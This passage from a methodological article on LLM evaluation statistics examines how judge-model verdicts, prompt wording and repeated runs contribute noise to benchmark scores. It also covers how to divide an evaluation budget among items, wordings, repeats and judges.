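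The instructions varied in three ways. The judge used either Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the label. The instructions either included no description of the task or stated that the prompt came from a coding-assistance task. Yorke ran all eight combinations twice on one day in October 2026, and the default combination a third time.

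The three default runs gave GPT-4.1 mini total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. Between any two of them, however, an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome. The other setups compare with the default as follows:

| Setup | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Own test–retest disagreement | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
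| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

For the label-only setup, the calculation is:

41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6) / 2 = 28.2 points

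Subtracting the default's noise alone would have given 20.5 points, and subtracting the label-only setup's noise alone would have given 36.0.

Most of that excess comes from ties. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The accuracy-first criteria have a much smaller excess, but about half of it comes from switched winners. The label-only instructions also drop other steps, such as writing a reference answer and correcting errors, so the experiment can't show that the missing reasoning caused the change.

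The coding description seems to matter mainly on the mathematics prompts, where it is false. Its excess was 5.5 points on those prompts and 2.2 points on the coding prompts, where the interval includes zero.

In an earlier experiment, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The total score moved by 0.18 points, while 38.3% of outcomes changed. Gemini judged the pairs only once, so Yorke could subtract only GPT-4.1's noise, which left 19.0 percentage points. If Gemini's verdicts were perfectly repeatable, the full formula would give about 28.7 percentage points.

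Repeats can be misleading. If an evaluator runs A twice on Monday and B twice on Tuesday, a change in the serving system overnight will look like an effect of the instructions, so it is better to alternate between A and B. A provider might also return a stored reply to a repeated request, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

### Why totals stay still while verdicts change

Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini, so nearly all the movement canceled out. Chance would produce a similar split, since if each change were a coin toss, the two directions would typically differ by about 10, or 2% of all prompts. Doubling the number of prompts would roughly double the number of changes but increase the typical difference by only about 40%, so a larger test gives steadier totals but not steadier individual verdicts.

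Even a small change in the total score can change a model's place in a close ranking. The three default runs put GPT-4.1 mini in 11th, 7th and 11th place when compared with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models.

Changes are concentrated near ties because a small shift in the ratings there can turn a tie into a win or a win into a tie. If the two ratings average zero, a one-step change in either produces a winner, whereas if they average 2, they have to fall by a total of four steps before the win disappears. Yorke measured each prompt's distance from a tie in the third default run. Using one of the two runs being compared would have exaggerated the pattern, since some prompts tie by chance in one run and not in the other.

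| Distance from a tie | Outcomes that change on a plain rerun | Average excess of the other seven setups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4% | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | 21.5 |
| 1 | 17.6% | 23.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 5.5% | 10.3 |

With new instructions, the excess of changed outcomes over run-to-run noise is largest at a distance of 1 from the tie. More outcomes change at the tie itself, but more of those would have changed without new instructions.

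The noise Yorke measured is high compared with other measurements. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran four judge models ten times at temperature zero. On comparisons between pairs of answers, test–retest disagreement ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yorke suggests that the output format may explain much of the gap, since the label-only setups disagreed only 2.0% to 7.0% of the time. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before their verdict, so the choice of models to compare probably matters more. Yorke picked two models with nearly equal scores, which produces many close calls, while Ayyagari compared ten newer models with old versions of GPT-4. Yorke's outcomes also combine two judge calls, either of which can change between runs.

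Ayyagari found the same contrast between totals and verdicts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 4.9% of verdicts on Arena-Hard changed between runs, while the sets of top-ranked models never changed. But with the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

A steady total is enough for someone who only wants to know which of two models is better overall, but not for someone who uses the individual verdicts, for example as training data or to flag answers for safety review. In one of Yorke's cases, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples in the prompt and o3-mini's passed them all. The default judge gave a decisive win to the failing program, then reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the run three months later.

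### A rough noise estimate for TriBench-Ko

*TriBench-Ko* reports enough to make a rough version of this correction. With two variants, the flip rate calculated from the strict and mean scores is the rate at which the two variants disagree. The comparable measure of noise is the share of answer pairs that disagree under the repeat protocol. The share of targets with any change is not comparable, because it would be higher over five answers than over two.

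| Model | Prompt-variant flips | Input-variant flips | Disagreeing pairs under repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 5.6% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.6% | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| kt-midm-2.0 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| gpt-4o | 18.6% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| phi-4 | 19.6% | 7.6% | 0.9% |

Subtracting gpt-4o's 2.0% run-to-run noise leaves about 16.6 points for changes to the prompt and 8.4 for changes to the input. For kt-midm-2.0, the same subtraction leaves almost none of the prompt-variant flips, so there is no sign that the prompt's wording affected its answers beyond noise.

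These figures are only a rough guide, because the noise estimate comes from different items than the prompt-variant flips. The prompt-variant items may include more close calls than the repeat items, and Yorke's results show how much noisier close calls can be. *TriBench-Ko* also never repeats the variants, and a leading prompt could make a model's answers more or less consistent than a neutral one. Still, noise alone could explain gpt-4o's prompt-variant flips only if it were about nine times as high on those items as on the repeat items, which seems unlikely for one-word answers at temperature zero.

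Running every prompt variant a second time would distinguish the effect of a change from run-to-run noise, and would take 794 more short calls per model. The repeats might show that there is no noise to subtract, as they did for the two models that Zhou and colleagues checked. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each selected the same genes every time they received an identical request. But when the researchers changed the wording slightly, the overlap between the two selections was 100% for Claude, 85% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini.

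An evaluator looking for a shift in one direction can use the McNemar test even without repeats, because noise should produce about as many flips one way as the other. But the test misses changes that go both ways in equal numbers.

### Noise from the model and noise from the judge

When a judge model labels the answers, a changed label can come from a new answer or from a new reading of the same answer. The evaluator can separate the two by saving the answers and labeling them again:

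1. Generate an answer to each prompt and save it.
2. Have the judge label every saved answer at least twice, and calculate how often two labels of the same answer differ.
3. Generate a second answer to each prompt, have the judge label it, and calculate how often the labels of the two answers differ.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

Suppose the labels differ for 5% of the saved answers and for 12% of the prompts with new answers. The judge then accounts for 5 percentage points, and differences between the answers account for the other 7. Here the evaluator subtracts the full 5 points because the same judge labels the answers in both steps. The estimate assumes that the judge's errors are independent across calls.

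Larsen's check for judge noise was similar but covered only answers that happened to be identical. Saving the answers lets the check cover all of them, including the varied and borderline ones, where a judge is most likely to be inconsistent.

Grading saved answers again can't replace generating new ones. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested four versions of a model on 200 prompts, twice, at temperature zero. The judge, Claude Opus, was consistent when it graded the saved answers from one of the runs five more times. But the two runs ranked the four versions differently on safety, and at most one answer in 100 was identical in both. Typically, the two answers to a prompt matched for the first 390 to 522 characters and then diverged. Repeating only the grading would not have revealed that the ranking could change from run to run.

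*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that process images and text, scored identical outputs three times and found that the scores varied very little. This supports the choice of judge but doesn't show that the tested models would give similar answers if run again.

### Formal tests of consistency

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes two significance tests for agents given reworded instructions or slightly altered tasks, but only one separates the effect of the change from run-to-run noise.

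Their test of final results takes perfect consistency as its null hypothesis. It averages the pairwise agreement between the original and altered versions of each task, then checks whether the average over all tasks is significantly below 1. An agent that sometimes fails when an unchanged task is rerun will also score below 1, so a significant result doesn't show that the rewording had any effect. The test also isn't really needed, since a single disagreement disproves perfect consistency.

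The test of the agent's actions is more useful. The evaluator runs each task at least twice in its original form and at least twice in its altered form, then scores how similar the sequences of actions are. For each task, the test calculates:

difference = average similarity among original runs + average similarity among altered runs − 2 × average similarity between original and altered runs

If the alteration has no effect, this difference should average zero over many tasks, however noisy the agent is. The evaluator divides the average by its standard error and concludes, at the 5% level, that the alteration had an effect if the result is above about 1.64. When similarity is 1 for matching outcomes and 0 for all others, the difference is exactly twice Yorke's excess, so an evaluator could use the same test for yes/no answers. Each source item would then count as one task, because its targets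 are not independent.

Raj and colleagues tried their methods on two coding agents. In one alteration, the agent had to fetch the description of a software bug from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. With the Kimi-K2 model, the similarity between runs was 0.93 for the mix of actions but 0.55 for their order. The low score for order doesn't prove that the alteration changed the order, because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents also reorder their steps when a task is rerun unchanged.

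Some effects are so large that no test is needed to tell them from noise. When the same agent had to write its function calls in XML instead of JSON (both are common data formats), its accuracy fell to 0.1%. It kept producing XML that the scoring software couldn't read, although identical calls succeeded in JSON.

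## Dividing a budget among items, variants, repeats and judge models

A model's mistakes about one court decision tend to be correlated. If it misreads the mortgage decision, it may misjudge several of the five summaries, and it will probably repeat those mistakes when the evaluator reruns the prompts. Another judgment about the same decision therefore adds less information than a judgment about a new one.

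The *design effect* measures this loss. If each source item yields m judgments, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent judgments by a factor of:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The nondeterminism test in *TriBench-Ko* has 875 judgments from 35 source items, or m = 25 judgments per item. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 13, so the 875 judgments carry as much information as about 67 independent ones.

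| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 875 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 257 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 67 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 |

The paper doesn't report ρ, but gpt-5.4's scores imply a correlation of about 0.97 between repeats of the same prompt. Each judgment shares its source item with four other repeats of its prompt and 20 answers about other statements. Even if answers about different statements were uncorrelated, the test would give only as much information as about 180 independent judgments. An overall ρ of 0.5 would require a correlation of about 0.4 between answers about different statements on the same decision, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

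Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. Treating a model's 495 runs under one prompt as independent would make the confidence interval for its accuracy on new problems about half as wide as it should be. For accuracy on these 99 problems alone, the same interval would be about twice as wide as it should be, because it counts differences in difficulty between problems as noise. With correct intervals for new problems, the data couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

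### More items or more repeats

Miller's split of the variance extends to a test with n independent items and K repeats of each:

variance of the mean score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

With a between-item variance of 0.12 and a within-item variance of 0.04, the formula gives:

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, once each | 100 | 4.0 points |
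| 100 items, five times each | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 100 items, unlimited repeats | Unlimited | 3.5 points |
| 500 items, once each | 500 | 1.8 points |

Five hundred calls spent on new items give a standard error half as large as 500 calls spent on repeats.

These numbers are realistic for some tasks. Repeats can reduce the variance by at most a factor of 1 + within-item variance / between-item variance, which is 1.33 here. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found a median of 1.34 across models, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Repeats helped so little because a model's five runs on a problem either all succeeded or all failed about 80% of the time.

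The limit would probably be higher on a test with more problems of medium difficulty, or at a temperature above the 0.3 used for most of the models. With Miller's even spread of difficulty, the limit would be 3.

The comparison also changes when new items are expensive. The best number of repeats for a fixed budget is:

best K = √(within-item variance × cost of an item / (between-item variance × cost of a call))

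In the example above, five repeats are best if writing and checking an item costs as much as 75 calls. Three attorneys reviewing a court summary probably cost far more than that, so the formula would give a higher number of repeats. But the choice makes little difference. In the programming study, if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, the best number would rise from 5 to about 16, but staying at 5 would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

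The better reason to repeat is to estimate the within-item variance, which a single run can't show. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs in a pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

### The floor set by a single wording

If every item uses the same wording, adding items doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how another wording would have changed the average. With V wordings, the formula becomes:

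variance = wording variance / V + (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

Suppose the average score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a variance of 0.0004. With one call per item, the standard errors are:

| Items | One wording | Four wordings, each used for a quarter of the items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
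| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Unlimited | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

With one wording, the standard error cannot fall below 2 points. Dividing the items among four wordings lowers this minimum to 1 point without adding any calls.

An evaluator who ignores the error that adding items can't remove gets more overconfident as the test grows. In Messing's simulated tests, the wording, the judge model and the temperature all shifted the scores, with effects set to similar sizes. The usual 95% interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and only 5% of the time with 2,000.

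The floor doesn't matter to an institution that will always use the tested prompt. It also matters less when comparing two models, because a wording that shifts both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

### Measuring every source of variance at once

Messing's method, called Total Evaluation Error, estimates all these effects together. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, effects for the item, wording, temperature and judge model, an effect for each pair of these, and a remainder. A pair effect could be one judge's unusual strictness about one answer. The evaluator estimates the variance of each effect from a fully crossed test. To predict the precision of another design, the evaluator then divides each variance by the number of items, wordings, judges or repeats that average it out in that design.

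The safety test started with 36 requests from AILuminate, three in each of 12 hazard categories. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, answered them. After dropping three refusals, Messing had 141 answers, each of which counts as one item. Three judge models labeled every answer as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of their instructions at three temperatures, eight times each:

141 answers × 5 wordings × 3 temperatures × 3 judges × 8 repeats = 50,760 calls

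The calls cost about $12 in total. The variance of a single label came from these sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 43.9% |
| Remainder, including variation between repeats | 28% |
| Differences between answers in the same category | 18% |
| Wording changing the label of particular answers | 4% |
| Everything else | About 6% |

On average, the judges rated 94% of the answers safe, and all three agreed on most answers. They disagreed mainly on a few borderline cases.

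Messing used these components to project how other designs would perform:

| Change to the design | Projected change in standard error |
|---|---|
| Full design, with twice as many answers | −22% |
| Full design, with five more repeats | Almost none |
| Full design, with one judge instead of three | +44% |
| One wording and one judge, expanded to three of each | −49%, at 9 times the cost |
| One wording and one judge, expanded to five wordings, three judges and eight repeats | Only slightly better than three of each, at 120 times the cost |

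The first and third rows are converted from the changes in variance that the paper reports, −38.7% and +106%. If all of the variance were inversely proportional to the number of answers, doubling the answers would halve it. The reduction of only 38.7% implies that about 23% of the variance in the full design would remain however many answers the evaluator added.

The 141 answers are also less independent than the analysis assumes, because most requests produced four answers each. The published model has a term for the hazard category but none for the request, so it may overstate how much information each answer adds.

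#### A small share can dominate the average

Messing tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 72,000 calls. In the April 2026 version of the paper, differences between questions in the same category account for 43.4% of the variance, differences in which questions are hard for each model for 20.6%, and variation between repeats for 19.8%. The general effect of wording accounts for only 0.5%, and its effects on particular models' averages account for another 1.5%.

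The effect of wording, which Messing calls negligible, is negligible for a single answer but not for the average. If a model answers 200 questions once under one wording, the components that shrink with the number of questions contribute about 0.0007 to the variance of its score, while the two wording effects, which don't shrink, contribute about 0.0029. Wording therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the uncertainty about the average, even though it accounts for only 2% of the variance in single answers.

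This explains the result of Messing's budget experiment, which compared three ways to use the same number of calls. The first two used a single wording, with one asking every question three times and the other asking as many different questions as possible. The third added questions first and then, after using all 200, added wordings. The first two stopped improving once they had used all the questions, while the third reduced the typical error to half that of standard single-prompt testing. But the estimate of the wording effect is rough because it rests on five wordings and three models, and the effect was small for two of the models.

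#### How far the results carry over

The share for judge disagreement depends on the scale of the analysis. It is 43.9% in Messing's main model, which works directly with probabilities, and 87% in a logistic model, which is often better suited to outcomes as lopsided as 94% safe. Judge disagreement is the largest source in both models, but the projected gains don't apply to tests with a different share of safe answers.

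They also depend on the judges. In a separate check, disagreement about particular answers accounted for 23.8% of the variance with the original judges, which differed in capability, and 60.6% with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger judges therefore still disagreed. The estimated effect of wording is probably too low, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and people's wordings would differ more.

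Averaging over several judge models can make labels more accurate, though it doesn't correct a mistake that the judges share. In one test, nine people said which country each of 50 responses favored. A single combination of judge model, wording and temperature matched the human majority on 76.3% of the responses on average, and averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to about 80%. Labels that varied more between combinations were also more likely to be wrong. The combinations always matched the majority on the third of responses that varied least, but only 54.6% of the time on the third that varied most. An evaluator with a few hours of expert time would therefore do best to spend them on the answers whose labels vary most.

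Using several judges also makes it harder to inflate a score. In Messing's simulation, a developer who tried ten setups and published the best one gained 0.26 points on a five-point scale. Averaging over eight wordings with one judge reduced this gain by 12%, while five wordings with three judges reduced it by 46%.

### Why the best split depends on the task

The format of the judges' answers can change the best design. Messing had the same three judges assess political leaning in two ways. When they rated each response on a scale from 1 to 5, differences between responses accounted for 72.4% of the variance. When they chose the more conservative of two responses, disagreement between judges mattered much more. Using one judge instead of three increased the variance of the average by 23% with ratings and 101% with choices between pairs.

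On other tasks, answers vary far more with the wording of a question than across repeats. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked models about the same moral cases using different forms of yes/no question. When answers varied across forms, the form of the question accounted for 90.2% of the variance in the median setup, and repeats for 9.8%. Repeating one form many times would give a precise result for that form but wouldn't show whether another form would produce a different one.

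The choice of model can affect scores more than the documents being scored. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same documents, and differences between documents accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. Averaging over providers helps if the models broadly agree on which documents score high and their individual errors partly cancel. If the models measure different things, the average has no clear meaning.

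*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how a variance decomposition can overstate the case for testing more languages. The study collected 12,933 answers about 20 brands, using eight languages, three AI providers and 15 prompts, and scored each answer with a sentiment classifier. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores, but only 5.1% when the English answers were excluded.

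English made up an eighth of the answers but 591 of the 668 negative scores. The classifier was trained on the sentiment of tweets in eight languages, of which only English was in the study. The English answers may really have been more negative, or the classifier may have worked differently in English. If the classifier caused the difference, collecting answers in more languages would only have measured its flaws more precisely.

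An earlier version of the study also projected how evaluators should divide their queries. Żatuchin withdrew that analysis because it extrapolated from only three repeated prompts and gave no margins of error. The prompts also asked for different things (a description, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation), so differences between them don't measure sensitivity to wording. An evaluator should validate the scoring method and check that the variants are equivalent before using a decomposition to allocate a budget.

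### An average or the reliability of each answer

The discussion so far assumes that the evaluator wants a precise average, but a court may want to know which statements the model is likely to get wrong, and how often. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures each question's success rate across different wordings, because individual answers can change while the average stays the same.

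This aim requires many more answers per target. If a model has an 80% chance of judging a statement correctly, five independent answers estimate that chance with a standard error of 18 percentage points, 20 answers with 9 points and 100 answers with 4 points. Adding new statements doesn't make this estimate more precise. Broadwater's stress test, with 100 answers to each prompt at temperature zero, uses most of its budget for repeated answers.

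Statistical models can reduce the number of answers needed if the evaluator only wants to know how reliability is distributed across the whole test. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a curve to the success rates of all the tasks together and tests this method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 80 recorded trials per task. With ten trials per task, the method predicted results over longer series of trials better than the direct calculation did. An evaluator who wants to know which statements are unreliable still has to collect more answers to them.

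The evaluator also doesn't have to fix the number of calls in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes stopping rules, which end a test when more data would no longer be worth the cost. The evaluator has to choose the rule before testing begins, because an evaluator who stops whenever the score looks good will overestimate the model.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide called *AI 800-2* in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version seems to have appeared. The guide is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results.

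According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also discusses sensitivity analyses for prompts and warns that prompt format may affect results in ways the statistics don't capture.

The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task in their own work on agents, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They argue that only repeats can separate predictable failures from unpredictable ones. This is a good reason to repeat tests of agents, whose results often change between runs. For one-word answers at temperature zero, running every item five times would waste most of the calls, and repeating a random subset would be enough to check whether the answers are stable.

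The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES also recommends a small pilot run, followed by several trials per item as the budget allows. If judge models do the scoring, it suggests considering more than one and requires a check against human labels. It recommends matching the summary score to the aim, such as a mean for typical performance and a worst case for risk. It leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritize. The guide excludes tests of refusals and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore doesn't formally cover the overcompliance test in *TriBench-Ko*, though much of the advice still applies.

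To choose the number of items, NAAIMES recommends a *power analysis*, which calculates how many are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose a court requires a certain accuracy and wants an 80% chance of detecting a model that falls 5 points short. With a total variance of 0.16 per answer and the usual 5% significance level, the calculation is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.16 / 0.05² ≈ 500 independent items

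To detect a shortfall of 2.5 points, the court would need about 2,000.

### A plan for 2,000 calls

Suppose a court has 2,000 calls to test one model on statements about court decisions, and a parser scores the replies. The court could spend 400 calls on a pilot with 25 decisions, two statements per decision, four wordings per statement and two repeats per wording. Messing suggests a similar size of 450 calls, with 30 items, three wordings per item and five repeats per wording. The pilot here uses more wordings and fewer repeats, because two repeats are enough for a rough estimate of run-to-run noise.

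The following results are invented, but they match the variances of 0.12 and 0.04 used above:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between decisions | 0.04 |
| Differences between statements about the same decision | 0.08 |
| Wording changing the answer to particular statements | 0.03 |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 0.01 |
| Wording shifting the whole average | 0.0004 |

Estimates from a real pilot this small would be rough. One of Messing's pilots, with 4,050 calls, underestimated the full design's variance by 25.5%, although it ranked the main sources of variance correctly.

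The best use of the remaining 1,600 calls depends on the aim. In the table, a statement's success rate is the share of answers that would be right across all wordings and repeats.

| Plan | Standard error of the average | Typical error in one statement's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 320 decisions, five statements each, asked once, with four wordings divided among them | 1.7 points | 20 points |
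| The same, with one wording | 2.4 points | 20 points |
| 100 decisions, one statement each, eight wordings, two repeats | 3.6 points | 7 points |
| 100 decisions, one statement each, one wording, 16 repeats | 4.4 points | 18 points |

The first plan is best for estimating the average. It needs 1,600 statements with checked labels, slightly more than *TriBench-Ko* has. If the lawyers can check only half as many, the evaluator can use 160 decisions and ask about each statement in two of the four wordings. This raises the standard error to 2.2 points, which may be acceptable given that it halves the legal work.

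**For the reliability of each answer**, the third plan, with eight wordings and two repeats of each, is best. Sixteen repeats of one wording use the same number of runs but can't reveal statements that the model gets wrong only under another wording. Repeating each wording also lets the evaluator subtract run-to-run noise, as Yorke does.

An evaluator who mainly wants to find unreliable statements can search more efficiently in two stages. The first stage could ask about 300 statements under two wordings, using 600 calls. If the answers to 30 of them change, the remaining 1,000 calls allow about 33 more answers for each. The overall flip rate has to come from the first stage, since the second covers only statements whose answers have already changed. The evaluator needs the answer key to find stable errors, because they don't show up as changes.

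If a judge model has to label the answers, its calls count toward the same budget. The 1,600 calls would cover 800 answers with one judge or 400 answers with three. Given the variance components from Messing's safety test, the two designs are about equally precise, apart from the risk that a single judge is unusually strict or lenient overall. The evaluator can reduce that risk without using more calls by collecting 800 answers and sending each to one of three judges at random. All three should label the same answers in the pilot to show how often they disagree.
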